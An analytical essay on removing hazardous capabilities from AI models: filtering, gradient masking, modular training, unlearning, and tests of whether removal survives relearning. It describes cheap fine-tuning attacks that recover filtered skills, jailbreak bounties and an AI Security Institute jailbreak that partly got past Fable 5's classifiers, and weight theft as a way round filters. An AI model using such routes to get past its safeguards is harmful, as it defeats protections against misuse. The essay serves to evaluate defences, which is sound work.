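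The main reason seems to be that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. Filtering makes little difference on topics where the model would have learned little anyway. So a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this test, even though the average over all viruses looks like a success.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The model with 3 billion weights was the most expensive to restore. Its full recovery took 12–20 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost $47–79. I estimate that this took less than half a percent of the compute used to pretrain the model. The fine-tuning slightly worsened the model's predictions for non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved those for viral proteins.

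The filtered model regained some of the lost ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained well behind it.

Evo 2 is an open model of DNA whose developers left some viruses out of its training data. Scale, an AI data company, and its partners report that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

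### Does the same price apply to language models?

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking the filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues. They report that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens, which is about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. That is far more than 16 steps, but it is still cheap, because a run of that length takes close to ten hours on an H200 processor and costs about $50.

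Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable data for fine-tuning, which both estimates assume is already available. That is reasonable for proteins, since most of the sequences are in public databases. For a weapons-related subject, finding and sorting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text could be the hardest part, and some of the most useful material may not be public. The attacker also has to know how to fine-tune a large model.

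This makes control over data more valuable than it might seem. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the model got worse mostly on those families and didn't compensate by generalising from the rest. If developers filter out a subject and the relevant data is hard to get, an attacker can't easily substitute data on something similar.

The cost also rises with size. By the same conversion, recovery took about $15 of computing at 650 million weights and less than 15 cents at 35 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but it's hard to say how quickly. They found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and they note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite in text models.

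These estimates of what an attack requires could also be too low or too high. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2 models, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. But they tried only one kind of attack, and a less demanding one may exist. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that translates into an ability to cause harm.

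### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, which are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is relevant. A stricter classifier would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more relevant ones, and the model would still learn from those it missed.

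Shilov and colleagues' alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the unwanted text but controls which weights learn from it. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the target subject. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the rest of the layer. What happens next depends on the label:

- If a text is about the target subject, only the reserved weights change.
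- If a text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model reads it, so the model learns to manage without them.
- If the label is uncertain, training goes ahead normally and any weight can change.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Wybitul and colleagues used the same training to separate biology from other subjects, but left out this last step.

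The method's main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too, an effect known as absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. So less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering.

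They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until it was as good at biology as a model with no removal. Because they did the same with filtered models and with RMU, this is the cleanest comparison of durability available:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
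| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

About 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%) were biology text. Recovery after gradient masking or strict filtering therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. Recovery after RMU took about a tenth of the original amount.

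With gradient masking, the model needed 5–6% more compute than with ordinary training to reach the same general performance. It may resist recovering the capability partly because it is a slightly worse model. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, the two recovered the capability at the same rate in the later stages. I would treat gradient masking as about as durable as filtering.

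### One model with several versions

A hospital might need a model that knows virology, while the public version should lack that knowledge. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient masking so that one run produces every version.

Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. If E₁ is the main part of the layer and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules, the output for an input h is

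output = E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + m₃·E₃(h) + …

where each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but changes the shared weights only some of the time. General text sometimes passes through a randomly chosen module as well, so that the main part works whether or not the modules are on. To make a version without virology, the developer switches off that module, or deletes it before releasing the weights.

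Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language. In a model with 800 million weights, GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much training. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed more of the targeted capabilities as the models grew.

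The results are given as compute ratios, meaning how far through its training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A ratio of 1 means no removal. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. So filtering loses much of its effect when labels are missing, and GRAM works better. But even at 0.60, the model predicts text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. Much of that ability probably comes from general knowledge of English and of how papers and code look, which no filter would remove.

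The evidence that GRAM is durable is thin. Its fine-tuning test used a sample of about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times less than the attack on the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover part of the capability, as it would with filtering. They also don't know whether later training, such as turning the model into an assistant, would weaken the separation between modules.

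Lisp is the closest thing to a skill in these experiments, and it shows a limit of both approaches. A model without the Lisp module can still program because about 15% of its training data was code in other languages. To leave out programming altogether, a developer would have to filter or confine all that code, along with any other text that teaches the same way of thinking.

### How far the comparisons go

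Several of these methods "match filtering", but the tests behind that claim differ enormously in strength:

| Method | Works on a finished model | Largest model (weights) | Relearning data (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | 2 billion | about 8 million, in the Korean test |
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | No | 6.9 billion | 305 million |
| Protein filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | No | 3 billion | 1.3 billion |
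| Gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | No | 254 million | 92 million |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | No | 5 billion | 0.5 million |

A method that matches filtering after an attack of 0.5 million or 8 million tokens might not match it after 300 million. I would most like to see UNDO tested further, because its student starts with a remnant of the old weights, and a longer attack might recover some of the capability from them.

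Among the alternatives to fine-tuning, only distillation helps when a developer discovers a dangerous skill after training. Filtering and gradient masking require someone to have anticipated the danger. A developer who didn't must either train the model again or distill it using a large share of the original data. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of either, which is probably why people keep trying to make it work.

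## What have developers done with released models?

With its strongest models, Anthropic has mostly left dangerous capabilities in the weights and controlled who can use them. It said it had tried to reduce one such capability during training, but the announcement didn't describe the method or report how large the effect was. OpenAI couldn't control use of its open-weight model gpt-oss in the same way, because a company can't filter requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and measured how dangerous it became.

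### The attempt to weaken Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to a limited group of organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

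Some of Opus 4.7's weakness in cyber capabilities may have been deliberate. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that these capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

The announcement gives no further details on this. "Differentially" presumably means that Anthropic wanted to lower cyber skills more than other skills. It could have tried this by filtering the training data, leaving certain tasks out of the later stages of training, or using an unlearning method. "Experimented" doesn't indicate whether the effort worked.

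Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained identically except for the reduction would show the reduction's effect. Without such a version, the best available comparison is with the previous model, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

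Over the same period, Anthropic reported clear gains in software engineering, a closely related skill. A modest differential reduction could explain this pattern, but so could a test with little room left for higher scores. Even Mythos Preview scored only 83.1% on CyberGym, and Anthropic later dropped the test because the best models were close to the maximum.

Whatever the training did, it left a good deal of skill behind. In the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared several models with and without their safeguards:

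| Test | Safeguards | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | Off | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| | On | – | 7.1% | 1.0% | – |
| Firefox: attempts that gave a working exploit | Off | 0% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| | On | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | Off | 3.17 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

(An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Sonnet 4.6 is a smaller model.)

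The safeguards are classifiers that monitor the model's activations and block requests for things like exploits. On CyberGym, they lowered Opus 4.7's score by 66 points. Judging by the comparison with Opus 4.6, the training could at most have kept the score from rising, so nearly all of the measured protection came from the classifiers.

The filters' effect was also uneven. On OSS-Fuzz, another test of finding and exploiting flaws, Opus 4.8 gained the ability to write to forbidden memory on 18.1% of targets without the filters and 4.9% with them. Some attempts may still have succeeded because Anthropic doesn't block the search for flaws by default, since defenders need it as much as attackers do.

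If Anthropic used fine-tuning to reduce Opus 4.7's skill, the relearning experiments of Deeb and Roger and of Che and colleagues are a reason to suspect that much of the skill stayed in the weights. The announcement doesn't report a relearning test, so it doesn't show that the skill was removed.

### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Anthropic described a simpler policy for the next two Opus models. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Leaving out this training doesn't remove what a model has already learned about security from its pretraining text, or what it picks up while learning to program.

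Even so, the share of attempts that produced a working exploit in the Firefox test rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's improvement to its greater general capability. This is plausible because finding a flaw, much like debugging, involves reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Roland and colleagues had the same difficulty on a small scale with Lisp.

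Omission may still have slowed the growth. Only a second Opus 5, trained on cyber tasks as well, could show by how much.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, shows how much results can differ within one domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. These are the results with safeguards turned off:

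| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets the model could at least crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| | Targets fully exploited, of about 830 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| | Attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
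| CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is the clearest case because it measures both skills on the same software. The model gets a fully patched open-source program and an entry point for input, but no hint about where a flaw might be. The model scores 0.2 for an input that crashes the program through a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, with three levels between. Opus 5 crashed almost exactly as many targets as Mythos 5 but took control of fewer than a third as many.

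The second comparison has only 17 successes in total. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in 20. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence that the models differ in their ability to exploit vulnerabilities, since one produced 131 working exploits and the other 221, in 250 attempts each.

The Firefox test is weaker evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, although Anthropic draws that conclusion from it. The model receives a collection of crashes that an earlier model discovered and has to pick a promising one and turn it into an exploit, so it doesn't have to find any flaws itself. Models get partial credit for gaining control of a register (a small store of data inside the processor), an early step in exploitation.

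The size of the exploitation gap also depends on the test. Opus 5 produced 31% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. The model also receives more help in that order, with no clues on OSS-Fuzz, a set of crashes on Firefox and the patch that fixes the flaw on ExploitBench. Opus 5 may be weakest at working out how to use a crash, though three tests on different software aren't enough to establish this.

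The time allowed per task may also matter. On ExploitGym, where the task is also to exploit known flaws, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 fell behind when both had six hours.

(Anyone comparing these documents will find a different OSS-Fuzz score for Opus 4.8 in the Mythos 5 system card, where Anthropic reports that the model scored on 61.5% of targets. That appears to be a slip, because in the Opus 4.8 card 61.5% is the share on which it failed to score.)

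Opus 5 creates the same problem for a tester as the two halves of the science exam in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although it isn't an example of unlearning, because nobody removed its ability to exploit flaws. A developer who tested only for finding flaws would have judged Opus 5 about as dangerous as Mythos 5, while one who tested only for full exploits on OSS-Fuzz would have judged it far safer.

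### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The gap in exploitation largely disappeared when outsiders tested whole attacks. The UK AI Security Institute had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated computer networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its findings, which Anthropic reprints word for word, were:

- **The Last Ones**, a company network: Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts. In the earlier tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported six of ten.
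- **Doing Life**, a similar network with basic defences such as anti-virus software: no model has completed it. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one further than any other model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- **Cooling Tower**, an industrial control system: Opus 5 didn't complete it, but got further on average than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in three of ten attempts.

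The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they have a way in.

This may be because such attacks depend less on writing difficult new exploits. The institute built its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model that can chain these together could do well even if it is poor at breaking into a fully patched browser. Opus 5 did fall well behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests multi-stage attacks, but that result comes from only nine challenges.

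None of the institute's networks had people defending them, and nothing happened when the attacker set off an alarm, so the tests probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. The tests are still evidence against treating the exploitation scores as a measure of overall danger. If Anthropic had deliberately removed exploit development and reported the OSS-Fuzz result as proof, the model might still have been almost as able to attack a weak network.

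Anthropic's filters for Opus 5 roughly separate finding software flaws from exploiting them. Any user can look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who wrote it. The filters block exploit generation, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security) and the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers without the source code are more likely to need. Anthropic expects these filters to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time.

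### One model released in two forms

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic (2026) states that the two have the same underlying weights, so everything that makes Fable 5 safer for the public lies outside the model.

The cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe screens the model's activations on all traffic. The probe is a small classifier of the general kind that Zhang and colleagues used to look for hidden skills. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the results from both stages determine whether the exchange is blocked. If it is blocked in one of Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, and the development of frontier AI models.

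As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic reports that the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench. On average, the model had worked for 27 of the 300 allowed turns (steps) before this happened. Even so, Anthropic reports in the launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests when the filters blocked requests outright. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the filters.

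CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* points out that Fable 5 can still offer users the abilities of its fallback model, Opus 4.8, which are substantial without safeguards. With its own filters on, however, Opus 4.8 reproduced only 1% of the flaws in CyberGym.

How safe Fable 5 is therefore depends on how hard its filters are to get past. The launch announcement cites a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for successful attacks. In over 1,000 hours of work, participants found no universal jailbreak, which is a technique that unlocks most or all harmful cyber tasks at once. But according to the more detailed system card, most of that work targeted a similar set of filters on Opus 4.8. The public contest on those filters drew about 100,000 attempts, two of which succeeded, each at a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

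Anthropic acknowledges that a real attack might be harder to withstand than these contests. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filters blocked them.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but it didn't work reliably for long attacks. The institute was still developing the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

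One advantage of this arrangement over removal is that Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak by updating the filters. It can also give defenders the full model without training a second one, and change what the public may use. For example, when Opus 5 came out, Anthropic began sending the biology requests that it blocks on Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. With removal by fine-tuning, each such change would require more training and testing. GRAM, the modular method of Roland and colleagues, would be more flexible, but they tried it only on small models.

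The filters also affect legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic set them to catch most requests related to biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, though it reports that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic can repair this collateral damage without retraining the model.

The main disadvantage of filters is that anyone who obtains the weights can use the capability without them, which real removal would prevent. Anthropic writes that a sophisticated state with ample resources "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority.

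Anthropic has kept to this approach. In September 2026 it described a new pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Its biology and chemistry safeguards vary with the model's ability. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same filters against weapons as Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict some biology research.

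According to the same summaries, Anthropic filtered the training data using methods "including deduplication and classification". The phrase could cover removing hazardous text, which Chen and colleagues had tested at Anthropic in 2025, but it could equally refer to ordinary quality control.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI couldn't rely on filters like these for gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in August 2025, the company needed to know what it could do if someone retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out.

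They call the procedure malicious fine-tuning. It has two separate parts, both of which try to make the model as capable as possible:

- **Biology:** They collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training reinforces what succeeds. The model could browse the web while it worked.
- **Cybersecurity:** They trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Here it could write and run code over many steps.

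OpenAI compared the retrained models with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models. Its standard was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a capability needs strong safeguards before release.

The retrained gpt-oss stayed below the High level. Wallace and colleagues found that it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of gpt-oss-120b and concluded that the model stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity, even though the testers had used OpenAI's own advanced training tools.

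OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what was already available. It found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any special training, and it went ahead with the release.

This test resembles a relearning test, but only the model's final level of skill matters, not how quickly it gets there. The model may have hidden the skill, never had it or learned it during the test, but the difference doesn't matter because it wouldn't matter to an attacker. OpenAI could therefore judge the release without showing that it had removed anything.

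Gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to become very dangerous, not because a safeguard held, so a stronger model might fail the same test. The developer would then have to weaken the model, for example by filtering its training data, or keep the weights private.

A pass also means less if the attack was weak. OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than almost any attacker, so in 2025 it probably got more capability out of gpt-oss than most others could have. But people will keep finding better training methods and tools, and OpenAI won't be able to withdraw the weights if someone later gets more out of the model than it did.

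The comparison with other open models is less reassuring than the comparison with the High level, because it shows only that one release adds little to the existing risk. If every developer used that argument, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase could be large.

OpenAI got outside criticism of its methods before the release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results and reviewed whether the procedure could show that gpt-oss-120b would stay below High. The review covered cybersecurity and the combined biology and chemistry category, but not AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

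Malicious fine-tuning would be an interesting test for Opus 5. Anthropic measured its exploitation skills with the safeguards off, using standard test software and no extra training in exploitation. Opus 5 already causes crashes about as often as Mythos 5 and gains partial control of Firefox almost as often, so a little training on exploits might close much of the remaining gap between them. Someone who stole the weights could do this training, though customers can't.

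## How should a removal claim be tested before release?

A developer should start with tests that take little time and compute and could show that the skill survived, then run more demanding ones only if the model passes. The individual tests are not new, but there is no standard procedure, which, as Shankar and colleagues point out, makes studies hard to compare. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes several tests, including jailbreaks, fine-tuning and a search for latent knowledge, on one model from which knowledge of Harry Potter had supposedly been removed. The gap in performance between this model and the original shrank when the tests used trivia questions.

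Published tests suggest six steps:

1. State the claim. This stops a developer from presenting a narrow result as a broad one.
2. Split the capability into sub-skills. This catches a skill that survives behind a good average.
3. Test held-out examples of each sub-skill in several formats. This catches a model that fails only on its training examples, or only in one style of question.
4. Test harmless tasks close to the target. This catches general damage that looks like removal.
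5. Run relearning tests against a filtered reference model, or the best substitute. This catches suppression.
6. Test again after compression, further fine-tuning or any other change. This catches a removal that doesn't survive in the version people use.

### Stating the claim

To be testable, a removal claim must specify the tasks, the highest acceptable score and how much effort an attacker may use. "The model no longer has cyber skills" is too vague to test, but a developer could test this invented claim: "After fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens of security text, the model writes a working exploit for at most 1% of these 500 flaws."

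The developer should fix the limit before seeing any results. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), a study of models that read both images and text, required each original model to beat a model trained without the forget set by at least 15 points on the forget questions. One model beat it by only 14, and the study excluded that model instead of lowering the limit.

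The right target is sometimes a score above random guessing. In the main experiments of Khan and colleagues, models trained without the forget set still answered 77–85% of its questions correctly, because other knowledge was enough to work out the answers. A developer worried about a dangerous skill may want a lower score anyway, but getting it means removing more than the forget set taught.

### Why each sub-skill needs its own limit

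Suppose a developer splits a skill into four sub-skills, tests each with two-option questions, and will release the model if its average accuracy is at most 0.60. The model scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.78. The average is 0.57, so the model passes, although it still answers 78% of the questions on one sub-skill correctly. Adding six more sub-skills at 0.50 would lower the average to 0.53 without making the model any safer.

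Averages are even less reliable when some scores fall below chance, because a model that usually picks the wrong option can still tell it from the right one. If one of the three scores of 0.50 were 0.22, the average would be exactly 0.50, which would look like perfect forgetting. The limit should therefore apply to how far each sub-skill's score is from chance, in either direction.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) studied nine unlearning methods. One of them, RMU, was used to make Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads images and text, forget certain people, landmarks, cars and fruits. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of them fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the questions named the same things in words, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model had lost the link between a picture and a name but kept nearly all the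 facts. Someone who saw only the average of the two final scores, 43%, might think it had lost half of what it knew.

Dividing a skill into parts is a judgement call. One sensible way is to follow the stages of a real attack, since the results for Opus 5 show that a model can be strong at finding flaws and much weaker at exploiting them. It would also help if outside experts listed the parts, because the developer's own list will probably resemble the forget set.

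### How many questions are enough?

For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy this is about 10 points with 100 questions and 3 points with 1,000. The table shows what this means for a two-option test. A test "misses" a model here if its score is within the margin of 50%, so that it could pass for guessing:

| Questions per sub-skill | Margin at 50% | Highest score that rules out a true accuracy of 60% | Chance of missing a model whose true accuracy is 55% |
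|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 50% | 82% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 55% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 57% | 11% |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points | 58% | under 1% |

A score no different from guessing on 100 questions is therefore very weak evidence that the capability has been removed. These numbers apply to each sub-skill separately, so a test with 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten sub-skills has only 100 for each.

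Testing many sub-skills also produces false alarms. If a test covers 20 sub-skills and the model is guessing on all of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one score will land above the margin. The right response is to retest that sub-skill with new questions, because dropping it or blaming chance would defeat the purpose of splitting the skill.

Tasks such as writing an exploit need a different calculation, because one success can matter. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 100 failures are compatible with a rate of 3%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts and can tell which ones worked has a 95% chance of finding at least one success.

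### Checking the test itself

Some errors make a test meaningless however many questions it has. Khan and colleagues propose checking for these before anyone interprets a score, and they found several examples:

- The original model may never have had the skill. On one benchmark of invented people, it answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly, compared with 6.2% for a model trained without them. That left 13 points for unlearning to remove.
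- The forget set and retain set may overlap. A popular benchmark, MMBench, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. A random split puts a copy of about half of the forget questions in the retain set.
- The scoring program may not measure correctness. One lenient rule accepted any answer that contained the right letter. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 87% on this rule, and 84% when the researchers deliberately marked a wrong letter as right.
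- The code may not do what the developer intended. Two plausible mistakes in training wiped out the memorisation that the experiment depended on, and both runs finished without an error message.

Scoring the model against deliberately wrong answers is a cheap check that any developer could copy.

The order of the answers can also change the result. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, moved the right answer from option A to option D in a test of models trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge. For the model unlearned with gradient difference, the unlearning score, which is 100 minus accuracy, rose from 76 to 100. The same model's accuracy had therefore fallen from 24% to zero. It gave nearly the same gibberish for every question, with a strong lean towards A, and was right whenever A was right. Guessing would also produce a score of about 76,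 so even the original result was little evidence of what the model knew.

The remedy is to ask each question with its options in several orders, as *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* did with all 24 possible orders. Reordering can reveal knowledge the model still has, as well as errors. Khan and colleagues trained a model on questions in several orders, then used unlearning to remove them. Of the questions the model then got wrong in the original order, it answered 25% correctly in every other order they tried, compared with 6% for a model never trained on the questions. On a second benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect doesn't always appear.

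The texts that usually serve as WMDP's forget set may not cover many of its questions, especially those on cybersecurity. *SHRED* (2026) searched these texts for long words from the right answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. The true coverage is uncertain, because many matches were coincidences and answers that consist of numbers or short commands probably counted as missing. Questions outside the forget set are useful for a release decision, because an attacker won't limit their questions to what it covers. But a high cybersecurity score after unlearning may be due to a forget set that was too narrow rather than a weak method.

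Chew and colleagues list three broader pitfalls in their field:

- Researchers test forgetting on the examples they used for unlearning. The gap between those examples and new ones was much larger for questions with pictures than for text alone.
- They test on facts they have just taught the model. With NPO, accuracy on such facts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while facts from pretraining faded much more slowly.
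- They compare methods at one shared setting. RMU clearly beat a variant of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.00001, and clearly lost to it at 0.00005.

The second pitfall probably matters most for a removal claim because dangerous skills come from pretraining. Deeb and Roger found the same contrast in text models. The third affects which method a developer picks, but not how the finished model should be tested.

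### Asking in more than one way

A model should fail on a removed sub-skill however a user asks for it, including when the user writes in another language, wants an answer in the model's own words, or asks over a long conversation. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) varies details such as whether option labels are capital or lowercase, adds an "I don't know" option, and then asks the model to reconsider its choice.

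Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, show how much a simple follow-up can change. They asked Llama 3 8B the WMDP biology questions. In one test they then asked it to reconsider. In another they told it when it was wrong, and in a third they also barred it from repeating its first answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

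| Model | First answer | After "reconsider" | After hearing it was wrong | Second choice, among the three options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 67.5 |
| NPO with a retain set | 25.4 | 52.8 | 70.9 | 61.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 31.9 | 36.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33 |

A guesser who is told that an answer is wrong and picks another will be right half the time overall, so the scores in the fourth column are less dramatic than they look. The last column is the fairest test, and there the first two methods score about twice as high as guessing. Asking the NPO model to reconsider, without hinting at whether it had been right, doubled its accuracy.

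RMU held up much better, but Pan and Wang suspect that the model had become rigid. When they told it that an answer was wrong, it changed that answer only 17.6% of the time. When it had to choose a second answer, it did only slightly better than guessing. Relearning tests on RMU models show that a developer who stopped here might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Graders also have to read what the model writes. Liao and colleagues report that an NPO model produced only line breaks when asked in English about a bacterial secretion system, but fluent text when asked in Spanish. They present this as evidence that the knowledge survived. But the Spanish reply they print is a story about a woman's surgery and doesn't answer the question. The example shows that the damage depended on the language, but not that the model still knew the answer.

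Testing a model on nearby harmless tasks, such as those in WMDP++, shows whether its failure is specific to the target. Liao and colleagues tested a gradient difference model that gave the same string of symbols when asked about a virus protein and when asked what year Israel was founded. A model like that fails at questions in general, so its low score on hazardous ones is not evidence of selective removal. To catch milder damage, at least some of the harmless questions should cover topics closely related to the hazardous ones.

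### When a relearning test teaches the skill

A relearning test can make removal look less effective than it was if the training teaches the model something new. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* demonstrates this with Phi-1.5, which is older than the TOFU benchmark, so its training data couldn't have included the benchmark's invented authors. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, the model did significantly better on held-out questions. The benchmark evidently contains patterns that give answers away. In a test of an unlearned model, this improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

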